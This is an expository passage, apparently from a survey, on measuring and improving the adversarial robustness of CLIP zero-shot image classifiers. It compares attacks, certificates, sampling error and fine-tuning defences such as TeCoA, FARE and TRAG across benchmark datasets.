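A weak test can make plain CLIP look more robust than a model trained to resist attacks. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP with XCiT-L12, an image classifier from a public ranking of robust models. They used FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, to push both models towards a chosen wrong class, and their table follows the attack over 80 steps. They concluded from what they call quick experiments that CLIP was more robust.

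| Step | CLIP, correct class | CLIP, target class | XCiT-L12, correct class | XCiT-L12, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.7% | 20.1% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

The target class overtakes the correct one by step 40 for XCiT-L12 and by step 80 for CLIP, but it also started at a lower probability for CLIP (0.5%, compared with 7.3% for XCiT-L12). Over the 80 steps, that probability grew 64-fold for CLIP and about sevenfold for XCiT-L12. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on how many steps the attacker needed, so both models have failed if the final pictures lie within the permitted radius. Zhang and colleagues note that continuing the attack eventually changes CLIP's answer.

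These figures are class probabilities, not robust accuracy at a fixed radius, so they do not contradict the results of strong attacks. At a radius of 2/255, the two APGD attacks reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and 12 of the 13 other datasets, and to 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that CLIP resists adversarial examples made against other models. Part of their evidence comes from FGSM images with ε = 0.003. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is 0.77/255, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. CLIP's tolerance of such images doesn't show how it would handle attacks at 1/255 or more, especially attacks made against CLIP itself.

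Robust accuracy also depends on which errors the attacker aims for. The usual test counts a horse labeled "zebra" and a horse labeled "taxi" as equal errors. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* describes attacks on ImageNet pictures that aim for an error in the parent class, so that a horse is no longer classified as any kind of equine. TeCoA and FARE models resist these attacks poorly, and they also misclassify many of the altered pictures when given the original classes. Robust accuracy under the standard attack therefore doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are, or how well the model would perform if a user supplied broader class names.

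### Upper bounds and certificates

Since attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer on a given picture. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures with a correct answer and such a proof, is a lower bound, because some pictures without a proof may be robust as well. For one and the same classifier,

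$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R_\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Randomized smoothing is a way to get certificates for networks as large as CLIP. It treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier around it:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy.
2. Classify every noisy copy with the original model.
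3. Return the class with the most votes.

If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. The vote can therefore change only by a limited amount, which one can calculate without knowing anything about the network. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

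$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In practice, p is a statistical lower bound estimated from the votes, so the certificate holds with high probability, such as 99.9%.

The method suits zero-shot classifiers quite well. The noise affects only the image, so a user can store the embeddings of the noisy copies and recount the votes for a new list of class texts without running the image encoder again.

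The certified radius is often too small to be useful. With σ = 0.25, colour values between 0 and 1, and 99% of the votes for the correct class, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The smallest radius in the CLIP literature lets an attacker move each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture by 1/255, which can produce a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, well outside the certificate. More votes don't solve this. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies agreed, one could be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, and the certificate would cover an ℓ∞ radius of just 0.63/255.

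More noise would widen the certificate, but covering 1/255 with 99% of the votes would require a σ of about 0.65, or 167 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which would leave little of most pictures visible. At the radii in use, smoothing would therefore give a lower bound close to zero for most pictures, and the gap between the two bounds would be too wide to rank methods. The lower bound also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to CLIP used without the noise.

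Some defences come with theorems that resemble certificates. Liu and colleagues' method lets the image and text embeddings correct each other repeatedly until they settle at a stable pair. With z* for the settled image embedding, they prove

$$\|z^*(x+\delta) - z^*(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

The constant q measures how quickly the corrections settle, and L_x measures how strongly the image encoder's output responds to a change in the picture. The inequality is correct if both constants hold for every permitted change. Liu and colleagues estimated q from sampled trajectories, and the theorem assumes that some L_x exists. Without proven values for both, the bound cannot show that any particular picture is safe, so the evidence for the defence is still its accuracy under attack.

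### Datasets that reward a constant answer

On the averages in the first table, FARE4 leads TeCoA4 by 32.4% to 31.9%, and most of that lead comes from PCAM. FARE4 scores 50.0% on unaltered PCAM pictures and 50.2% on attacked ones, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer when two classes are equally common. TeCoA4 also scores 50.0% before the attack, but 44.0% after it. Neither model can tell tumours from healthy tissue. The 6.2-point gap between them on attacked pictures arises because TeCoA4 changes its answers under attack.

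Undefended CLIP reaches only 52.0% on PCAM, so it had almost no ability on that dataset to protect. Without PCAM, the lead shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, with averages over the other 12 datasets of 31.0% for FARE4 and 30.9% for TeCoA4.

FARE4's accuracy on PCAM rises from 50.0% on clean pictures to 50.2% under attack, although robust accuracy by definition can't exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures. This happens because Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all pictures of each dataset but attacked only 1,000 of them. They also attacked PCAM with only the cross-entropy version of APGD, because DLR needs more than two classes. The PCAM test is therefore weaker than the others, although a stronger attack could not fool a model that ignores the picture.

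EuroSAT raises the same doubt. It has ten classes, so a constant answer scores about 10%, and FARE4 scores 11.1% under attack. TeCoA4 scores 6.6%, although it does better than FARE4 on the unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues' ΔCLIP, trained from scratch against attacks, classifies 37.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly, twice as many as FARE4, but only 5.0% under attack. FARE4's higher score under attack is therefore weak evidence that it is the most robust of the three at classifying satellite images. On the 11 datasets other than PCAM and EuroSAT, TeCoA4 leads by 33.1% to 32.8%.

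The choice of datasets can change the ranking even if none of them is defective. On nine of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' test, which cover objects, textures, satellite images and fine-grained classes, FARE4 averages 23.8% at 4/255 and TeCoA4 averages 23.3%. When the average also includes the test's five datasets related to ImageNet, such as ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same thousand classes, TeCoA4 leads by 23.8% to 22.9%. TeCoA4 learned robustness from ImageNet's labels, so it gains from test sets that share those labels.

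### The share of accuracy that survives

Some researchers divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, to separate resistance to attack from the general ability to classify. Zhang and colleagues do this with pictures altered by an image generator, which they call foundation model-oriented robustness. Applied to the averages above, the division gives

$$\text{FARE4: } \frac{32.4}{61.1} = 53\% \qquad\qquad \text{TeCoA4: } \frac{31.9}{54.2} = 59\%$$

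This reverses the ranking, because an attacker can turn 47% of FARE4's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 41% of TeCoA4's. TeCoA4 also keeps a larger share of its correct answers on 11 of the 13 datasets. The exceptions are PCAM and EuroSAT, where FARE4 benefits from giving the same answer for almost every image.

The share has a serious flaw as a measure of merit, though. A model can raise it by getting worse on unaltered pictures, as long as the correct answers it loses are ones the attack would have made wrong anyway. The constant classifier is again the extreme case, with a share of 100%. On Flowers, FARE4 classifies 12.5% of pictures correctly under attack and TeCoA4 12.4%. But FARE4 classifies 58.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and TeCoA4 only 38.4%, so FARE4's share is 22% and TeCoA4's is 32%. FARE4 is the better choice for identifying flowers, even though its share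 is lower.

Robust accuracy is useful to users because it measures how often the model is right under attack. Researchers can use the share of clean accuracy kept under attack to measure how much of the model's existing ability the training protected. Readers can easily calculate either measure if a paper reports both the clean and attacked scores for every dataset.

### Sampling error

Attacks are slow. Two runs of 100 steps on 1,000 pictures from each of 14 datasets can take 2.8 million gradient computations for one model at one radius, so evaluators often attack a random 1,000 pictures per dataset. The standard error of a robust accuracy R measured on n pictures is

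$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R\,(1-R)}{n}}$$

With R = 44.3% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points to either side. This estimate can be checked against two papers that report attacks on the same TeCoA4 and FARE4 models on ImageNet, each with a different random selection of pictures. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the pictures differ.

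| ImageNet at 4/255 | TeCoA4 | FARE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 42.5% | 35.4% |

One score fell by 1.8 points and the other rose by 2.1. The difference between two independent samples of this size has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so both shifts could be due to chance. TeCoA4's lead shrank from 11.0 to 7.1 points, but in both papers it is too large to be explained by sampling error.

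Some differences between the two papers are too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR10, TeCoA4 scores 37.1% in one paper and 29.7% in the other, and FARE4 scores 34.6% and 27.2%. Both gaps are 7.4 points, more than three standard errors. The clean scores also differ (79.6% and 78.4% for TeCoA4), and sampling can't explain this because both papers measured them on all the pictures. The two teams must have processed the pictures differently. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR10 at its original 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to change. If Wang and colleagues enlarged the pictures to the model's input size before the attack, their attacker had far more numbers to change.

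Other scores are nearly identical. On ImageNet-R, TeCoA4 scores 41.9% in both papers, and FARE4 scores 40.6% and 40.7%. On OxfordPets, TeCoA4 scores 55.2% in both, and FARE4 scores 50.7% and 50.8%. Independent samples would typically differ by a point or two, so the two teams probably attacked largely the same pictures on these datasets, even though each team selected its pictures at random. The agreement shows that the attack is reproducible, but it doesn't double the number of pictures tested.

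Averaging across datasets reduces the standard error, to about 0.36 points for each of the 13-dataset averages of FARE4 and TeCoA4 at 4/255. If the samples were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is the size of FARE4's lead. These estimates account only for which images were sampled and not for the choice of datasets, which had a larger effect on the ranking.

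Evaluators can compare two models more precisely, without testing more pictures, by attacking both on the same pictures and counting where they disagree. Suppose one model passes on 340 of 1,000 pictures and another on 320. With independent samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points. If both models saw the same pictures and disagreed on only 120 of them (70 that only the first passes and 50 that only the second does), the standard error is √120/1,000, or 1.1 points. This is about half as large, but the lead is still not conclusive.

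### What to state with a score

For example, a full report of TeCoA4's result on OxfordPets would describe the model as a ViT-L/14 encoder fine-tuned with TeCoA on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. It would give the accuracy under attack, which was 55.2% on 1,000 randomly drawn pictures, with a standard error of 1.6 points. It would describe the attack as 100 steps of APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 100 with the targeted DLR loss, at a radius of 4/255 and a resolution of 224 by 224. It would also give the clean accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures, in addition to the 76.1% on the whole dataset, and the accuracy of always guessing the most common breed, which is about 3% because the 37 breeds are similarly frequent.

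Researchers should also report the class texts, since their wording affects both scores, and identify the sampled images so that others can attack the same ones. They should state which data they used to choose the training settings and the final model. If the model has an inference-time defence, they should state whether the attack took it into account. They should report the score for each dataset alongside any average, so that readers can exclude uninformative results, such as 50.0% and 50.2% on a two-class dataset, where guessing would score about 50%.

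## Robustness learned on ImageNet, tested on other datasets

Robustness learned on ImageNet carries over unevenly to other datasets. One fine-tuned CLIP model correctly classifies 74.4% of attacked pictures on STL10 but only 2.6% on a dataset of aircraft types. Part of the difference comes from the training objective. TeCoA trains the model to bring the attacked picture's embedding closer to that of the text for its correct class, while FARE trains it to keep the picture's embedding where the original CLIP put it. Most later methods modify or combine these two.

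### TeCoA: matching attacked pictures to texts

TeCoA stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced it in 2022. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off*, standard adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between pictures and texts. TeCoA keeps the text encoder frozen and trains the image encoder against it. For a photograph of a Labrador, one training step works like this:

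1. The frozen text encoder supplies an embedding for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class texts. These never change.
2. PGD alters the photograph, within the radius, to make the probability of "Labrador retriever" as low as it can.
3. The training program adjusts the image encoder's weights to raise that probability on the altered photograph.

In symbols, with s for CLIP's scale factor and K for the number of classes, training solves

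$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,s\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This is the min-max form of Mądry and colleagues, with the similarities to the class texts as the classifier's scores.

The 2022 paper reported its average gain of over 31 points and also compared two ways of applying the loss. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, while visual prompt tuning keeps them fixed and learns extra inputs, such as a pattern added to every picture. Prompt tuning worked better when the training used no texts, and fine-tuning worked better when it did. A plausible reason is that frozen weights help preserve the match between pictures and texts when nothing in the loss does so.

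*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the original recipe as ten epochs of training at a radius of 1/255, with only two PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues switched to ten steps and two epochs, which made the model far more robust on ImageNet. On their 13 other datasets, however, average accuracy under attack at 1/255 was 38.2% with either recipe, so a better score on ImageNet is weak evidence of better transfer.

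### Why TeCoA distorts other classes

TeCoA's loss depends only on how the picture compares with the 1,000 ImageNet texts. ImageNet has classes for sports cars, convertibles and minivans, but none for an Audi or a BMW. Fine-tuning can therefore move the embeddings of an Audi convertible and a BMW convertible to the same point without raising the loss, as long as that point is close to "convertible". This may even lower the loss, because training moves every picture of a class towards the same text. If a user later supplies the names of car models, the classifier needs the differences between those cars, which fine-tuning may have removed.

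The clean scores fit this explanation. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with TeCoA at 4/255, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 74.9% to 75.2%, but its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% on StanfordCars and from 79.2% to 38.4% on Flowers.

The loss also does not depend on the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity divides it out. An encoder could double the length for some pictures and halve it for others without changing the loss. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, which uses the same cosine similarity, but it matters for assistants such as LLaVA, whose language model receives features that have not been scaled to a fixed length.

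### FARE: keeping the embedding in place

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither texts nor labels. A frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, embeds the unaltered picture. PGD then looks for the permitted change that moves the trained encoder's embedding as far as possible from that point, and the weight update pulls it back:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

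The permitted pictures include the unaltered one, so a small loss means that its embedding has hardly moved either. In the example of the two convertibles, moving both embeddings to one point would now raise the loss, because the original CLIP had them at different points. The squared distance also penalises changes in an embedding's length.

FARE preserves embeddings better than TeCoA. On 500 ImageNet validation images, the mean squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' embeddings of the unaltered image was 292.7 for TeCoA4 and 47.6 for FARE4 (the 4 means training at 4/255). Under a 100-step attack at 4/255, the distances rose to 335.0 for TeCoA4 and 81.9 for FARE4, so most of TeCoA4's displacement was present before the attack.

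FARE could have been trained on any set of images, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet, as TeCoA does, to make the comparison fair. The 13 test datasets did have some influence on training, though. In trials with a smaller encoder, a higher learning rate gave better robustness on ImageNet, but the team chose a lower one because it gave better clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets. They ran these trials with FARE's loss and used the resulting settings for TeCoA too.

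| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE4, clean | FARE4 at 2/255 | FARE4 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 89.6% | 74.4% |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| OxfordPets | 93.2% | 87.1% | 72.4% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet (source) | 74.9% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| StanfordCars | 77.9% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 58.1% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 18.3% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
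| FGVCAircraft | 31.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 2.6% |

Under perturbations of up to 4/255, FARE4 keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy on STL10 and Caltech101, but about a fifth on cars and an eighth on aircraft. TeCoA4 shows the same pattern, and the two models are about equally robust on average.

FARE and TeCoA differ more clearly in how much accuracy they lose on unaltered images. Averaged over the 13 datasets, clean accuracy is 73.1% for the original CLIP, 61.1% for FARE4 and 54.2% for TeCoA4. Training at 2/255 reduces clean accuracy less, to 67.0% for FARE and 60.0% for TeCoA, but those models' robust accuracy at 4/255 is only 20.5% and 27.0%.

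Whether FARE4's robustness justifies its lower accuracy on unattacked pictures depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction a of all pictures is attacked at 4/255, the original CLIP is right on about 73.1% × (1 − a) of them, since it gets every attacked picture wrong. FARE4 is right on 61.1% × (1 − a) + 32.4% × a. The two are equal at a = 27%. Below that, the original CLIP makes fewer mistakes overall, though an attacker may choose the mistakes that do the most damage.

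### Does a stable embedding make every task robust?

FARE's appeal rests on an argument that mentions neither ImageNet nor any particular list of classes. If it worked without exceptions, training on one set of pictures would protect every zero-shot task at once. Its steps are these:

1. A zero-shot classifier uses a picture only through its embedding, and the class texts stay fixed.
2. The original CLIP classifies the unaltered picture correctly, so the correct class leads every other class by some margin in similarity.
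3. After fine-tuning, no permitted change moves the embedding further than a distance d from the original one.
4. A displacement of d can change each similarity only by a limited amount.
5. If the lead is more than twice that amount, the correct class stays in front whatever the attacker does.

Step 4 is a theorem. Schlarmann and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 compares the original and fine-tuned embeddings of an unaltered picture, but the proof works for any two nonzero vectors. It therefore also covers the fine-tuned embedding of an attacked picture z:

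$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(z),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

The bound also holds with the length of the fine-tuned embedding in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds applies. The factor of 2 arises because a displacement can change both the direction and the length of the embedding, and the proof accounts for each change separately.

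Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the attacker can displace it by 0.1. Each similarity can then move by at most 2 × 0.1/10, or 0.02. In the worst case, the correct class's similarity falls by 0.02 and a rival's rises by 0.02, so the correct class is safe if it leads by more than 0.04. In the earlier made-up example, "dog" had 0.27, "cat" 0.24 and "horse" 0.18. The lead over "horse" is 0.09, which is enough. The lead over "cat" is only 0.03, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat".

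Measured displacements are much larger than the one in this example. FARE4's mean squared displacement of 81.9 corresponds to a distance of about 9, not 0.1, so the embedding would need a length of about 900 for the bound to stay at 0.02. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) removes the effect of length by scaling all embeddings to length 1. It reports an average squared displacement of 0.194 across 15 zero-shot datasets for a FARE model under attack, which is a distance of about 0.44. A similarity could in principle change by that much, which is many times the typical lead. Step 3 therefore holds only for a value of d that is too large to guarantee anything.

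One can tighten the bound, because the attacker has to change the difference between two similarities. If r is the scaled picture embedding, Δr its displacement, and s_i and s_j the scaled embeddings of two class texts, the lead of i over j changes by

$$(s_i - s_j)\cdot\Delta r \;\le\; \|s_i - s_j\|_2\,\|\Delta r\|_2$$

in absolute value. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of different class names have an average cosine of about 0.75, which puts two texts about 0.71 apart. With a scaled displacement of at most 0.02, as in the example, the lead can change by only 0.014, so the dog is safe from "cat" after all. But with the measured 0.44 the lead can change by 0.31, ten times what "dog" has.

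FARE4 resists many attacks, so most of the displacement an attacker can produce probably lies in directions that hardly affect the ranking of the classes. This is an inference from the scores and does not follow from the theorem.

### Fine-grained classes

The condition in step 5 seems likely to fail for car models and aircraft types, because their pictures and names are so similar that the correct class can't lead by much. The scores show that it often does. If the original CLIP was right about a picture and the fine-tuned model is wrong under attack, the correct class's lead must have been too small to withstand the displacement. CLIP was right on 77.9% of the car pictures and FARE4 is right on 12.7% of them at 4/255, so the condition failed for at least 84% of the cars that CLIP had recognised. The same calculation gives a minimum of 92% for aircraft, but only 25% for STL10 and 23% for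 Caltech101.

It is still a hypothesis that small leads are the cause. The same scores would result if attackers could displace pictures of cars further than pictures of dogs, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured displacement only on ImageNet. Similar class names also reduce both the lead and the amount by which a given displacement changes it. If two aircraft names had a cosine of 0.95, their texts would be only 0.32 apart, and a given displacement would shift the lead less than half as much as for texts 0.71 apart. The relevant measure is therefore the lead divided by the distance between the texts, which is the picture's distance from the boundary between the two classes. Settling the question would require measuring the distance to the boundary and the displacement on the same pictures, for each dataset.

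Class similarity can't be the whole explanation. EuroSAT has ten broad classes of land use, and FARE4's accuracy there falls from 62.6% to 18.3% without any attack. The fine-tuning must have moved the embeddings of unaltered satellite pictures far enough to change most of the correct answers. FARE was trained to keep embeddings in place on ImageNet photographs, and its loss doesn't ensure that this extends to satellite pictures. CIFAR10 is another exception. Its ten classes are as broad as STL10's, yet FARE4 keeps only 45% of its clean accuracy there, less than the 58% it keeps on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The small size of CIFAR10's pictures may be part of the reason.

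The measurements by Cui and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that the most stable embedding gives the most robust model. In this table, "retained" means the share of the original CLIP's correct answers that the fine-tuned model still gives under attack.

| Method | Squared displacement under attack | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.194 | 39.7% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.381 | 42.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.476 | 34.5% |
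| AGFT | 0.613 | 45.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.695 | 36.7% |

FARE moves the embeddings least, but two later methods, PMG-AFT and AGFT, retain more correct answers, even though AGFT's squared displacement is three times FARE's. The direction of the displacement therefore matters as well as its size, and several later methods differ from FARE in direction.

### Overfitting to the source dataset

PMG-AFT starts from the diagnosis that TeCoA overfits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, a different team from the one behind ΔCLIP, found that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their remedy is to add two terms to TeCoA's loss:

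$$L = L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{orig}}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

Each P is a list of class probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far one list is from another. P_adv is the trained model's output for the attacked picture, P_orig is the original CLIP's output for the same attacked picture, and P_clean is the trained model's output for the unaltered picture.

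The terms have different effects when added one at a time. With TeCoA alone, average clean accuracy was 47.0% and robust accuracy was 27.0%. Adding the term that refers to the original CLIP raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%, so it mainly restored clean accuracy. Its small effect on robustness is unsurprising, because the original CLIP has no defence and is also given the attacked image. The last term raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

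These averages come from models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and attacked with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, an attack weak enough that undefended CLIP still scored 17.4% on average and 67.8% on STL10. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, the average fell to 1.7% for undefended CLIP, 10.3% for TeCoA and 17.9% for PMG-AFT. Both fine-tuned models scored considerably lower than under PGD, but PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points. On TinyImageNet itself, PMG-AFT does worse than TeCoA (13.4% against 17.0% under AutoAttack), as expected from a method that reduces overfitting to that dataset.

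Wang and colleagues also repeated the 2022 comparison between fine-tuning and visual prompts. With TeCoA's loss, prompts reached 18.3% accuracy under the PGD attack and 28.5% on clean images, far below the 27.0% and 47.0% of full fine-tuning. PMG-AFT's loss raised the prompts' accuracy to 22.7% and 36.0%. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) applies much the same two remedies to prompts that enter both encoders. It keeps predictions on clean and attacked images consistent and uses the frozen CLIP to limit overfitting.

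*AGFT* (2026) replaces the training labels with the original CLIP's class probabilities, softened or sharpened by a temperature setting. A label marks a picture as 100% Labrador and 0% golden retriever, which discards what CLIP had learned about how similar the two are. With the probabilities as its target, the model learns to keep the whole pattern of similarities under attack, not just the top answer.

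### Class texts that lie too close together

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the class texts, whose embeddings are too close together. Their average cosine of about 0.75 means that two class texts are typically about 41 degrees apart, while unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart. Even random sentences from Wikipedia were close together, so the wording of the prompts isn't the cause. When the team adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR100 to match these embeddings, its accuracy after 200 epochs was still far below that of a network trained on artificial, well-separated targets. But artificial targets are useless for zero-shot classification because they don't place "tiger" near "lion".

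Their method, LAAT, spreads the texts out but keeps their arrangement. It works like enlarging a cluster of towns around the North Pole until the outermost one reaches the equator:

1. Find the centre of the cluster of class texts and rotate the space so that this centre is the pole.
2. Measure each text's angle from the pole.
3. Multiply all these angles by the same factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 90 degrees.
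4. Rotate everything back.

If the largest angle is 45 degrees, a text at 30 degrees moves to 60. For ViT-L/14, the average cosine between CIFAR100's class names fell from 0.746 to 0.222, and neighbouring texts stayed close to each other. Training on the expanded texts reached nearly the same robust accuracy as training on the artificial targets. At test time, LAAT expands the text for a new class in the same way, using the factor computed from the training classes. LAAT also adds a term that keeps the embeddings of the clean and attacked versions of a picture similar. This term needs no labels, so it may help with new classes.

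Li and colleagues suggest that crowded texts may explain why TeCoA failed against strong attacks. Later results make this less convincing, because TeCoA4 uses the original, crowded texts and still reaches 44.3% on ImageNet at 4/255. The 2022 model was trained only at 1/255 with two-step attacks, which probably explains much of its poor performance at larger radii.

TIMA uses margins to address the same crowding. Ma and colleagues take an attacked picture's similarity to the most confusing wrong text and subtract its similarity to the correct text, which gives the DLR loss without its denominator. Two pictures can be equally similar to their correct texts but have very different margins, so the margin shows which classes are easiest to confuse.

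### Attention that shifts under attack

TGA-ZSR trains CLIP to keep its original text-guided attention when someone attacks a picture. This attention shows how strongly each region of the picture matches the class text. The method's designers trained it only on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that the same settings do worse on ImageNet. Similarly, the AGFT team had to find a new learning rate for PMG-AFT because its designers had tuned it on a smaller dataset. A method's published gain may therefore depend partly on the dataset its designers tuned it for.

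TeCoA's loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, and FARE's doesn't involve classes. Neither loss distinguishes mild errors from serious ones, which may be one reason TeCoA and FARE models resist attacks on the parent class so poorly.

### The latest comparison

In 2026, Cui and colleagues compared these methods with their own, TRAG. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255 and attacked it at the same radius with two versions of APGD, each run for 20 steps. Their published averages include ImageNet, but the table separates it from the 15 other datasets.

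| Method | Clean, 15 datasets | Robust, 15 datasets | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 32.0% | 32.1% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 51.4% | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| TRAG | 58.8% | 34.7% | 41.5% |

Separating ImageNet results from those on other datasets matters because TGA-ZSR beats TeCoA by 15 points on ImageNet but by only 2 on the other datasets. TRAG's lead over AGFT, the next most robust method, shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0 when ImageNet is excluded.

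TRAG penalises selected displacements. FARE penalises all directions equally, including many that affect no class. PMG-AFT and AGFT match probabilities, which concentrates the penalty on differences between the texts in the training list, and mainly on classes to which the original CLIP gave high probability. For the dog picture, the penalty for moving from "dog" towards "cat" would have about 400 times the weight of the penalty for moving towards "horse", because CLIP gave "cat" 400 times the probability of "horse". A class missing from the list has no direct weight.

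To cover such classes, TRAG takes ImageNet's class names and calculates how each text's embedding would respond to small changes in the vectors that represent its words. Directions with a strong response probably correspond to differences in meaning, whether or not a listed class happens to lie there. For each picture, TRAG combines the directions from the names that fit it best into a matrix M_x and adds the penalty

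$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\, \Delta r$$

to TeCoA's loss. If M_x is the identity matrix, this is simply the squared length of the displacement, as in FARE but with embeddings scaled to length 1.

The refinement adds little. When Cui and colleagues replaced M_x with the identity matrix and kept the rest of their training pipeline, average robust accuracy over all 16 datasets fell only from 35.1% to 34.4%, and clean accuracy from 59.6% to 58.7%. FARE alone reaches 29.3% robust and 57.1% clean accuracy. Most of TRAG's advantage over FARE therefore seems to come from combining TeCoA's loss with a FARE-like penalty, perhaps helped by a longer training schedule, rather than from the choice of directions.

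TeCoA may also be better than it looks here. Cui and colleagues trained it for ten epochs, as in the original recipe, and it reached 23.3% on ImageNet at 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA with the same encoder and the newer recipe, and it reached 34.5% at that radius under a longer attack, even though they trained it at only 1/255. The gaps between TeCoA and the later methods, at least on ImageNet, are probably due partly to differences in training recipe.

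The newer methods all still do poorly on fine-grained classes. Under attack at 2/255, TRAG classifies 81.0% of STL10 images correctly, but only 11.4% of the cars and 3.5% of the aircraft. AGFT does slightly better on cars (12.2%) and aircraft (4.8%). The original CLIP classified 58.6% of the cars and 19.2% of the aircraft correctly without an attack, so even the best of these models keeps about a fifth of that accuracy on cars and a quarter on aircraft.

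## How training data, captions and scale affect the transfer

The weak transfer to cars and aircraft has two possible explanations. Adversarial training may inherently protect a model only on the kind of data it was trained on. Or ImageNet may contain too little about cars for much robustness to carry over, in which case broader training data should help.

A small experiment suggests that narrow training data are partly responsible for the accuracy that models lose on other datasets after fine-tuning. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder on 100,000 images without adversarial changes, once using web images with their accompanying text and once using labelled ImageNet images. Average clean accuracy on 14 other datasets was 62.0% before fine-tuning, 62.1% after fine-tuning on the web images and 60.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet.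 On cars, the web images raised accuracy from 52.1% to 52.9%, while ImageNet lowered it to 46.6%.

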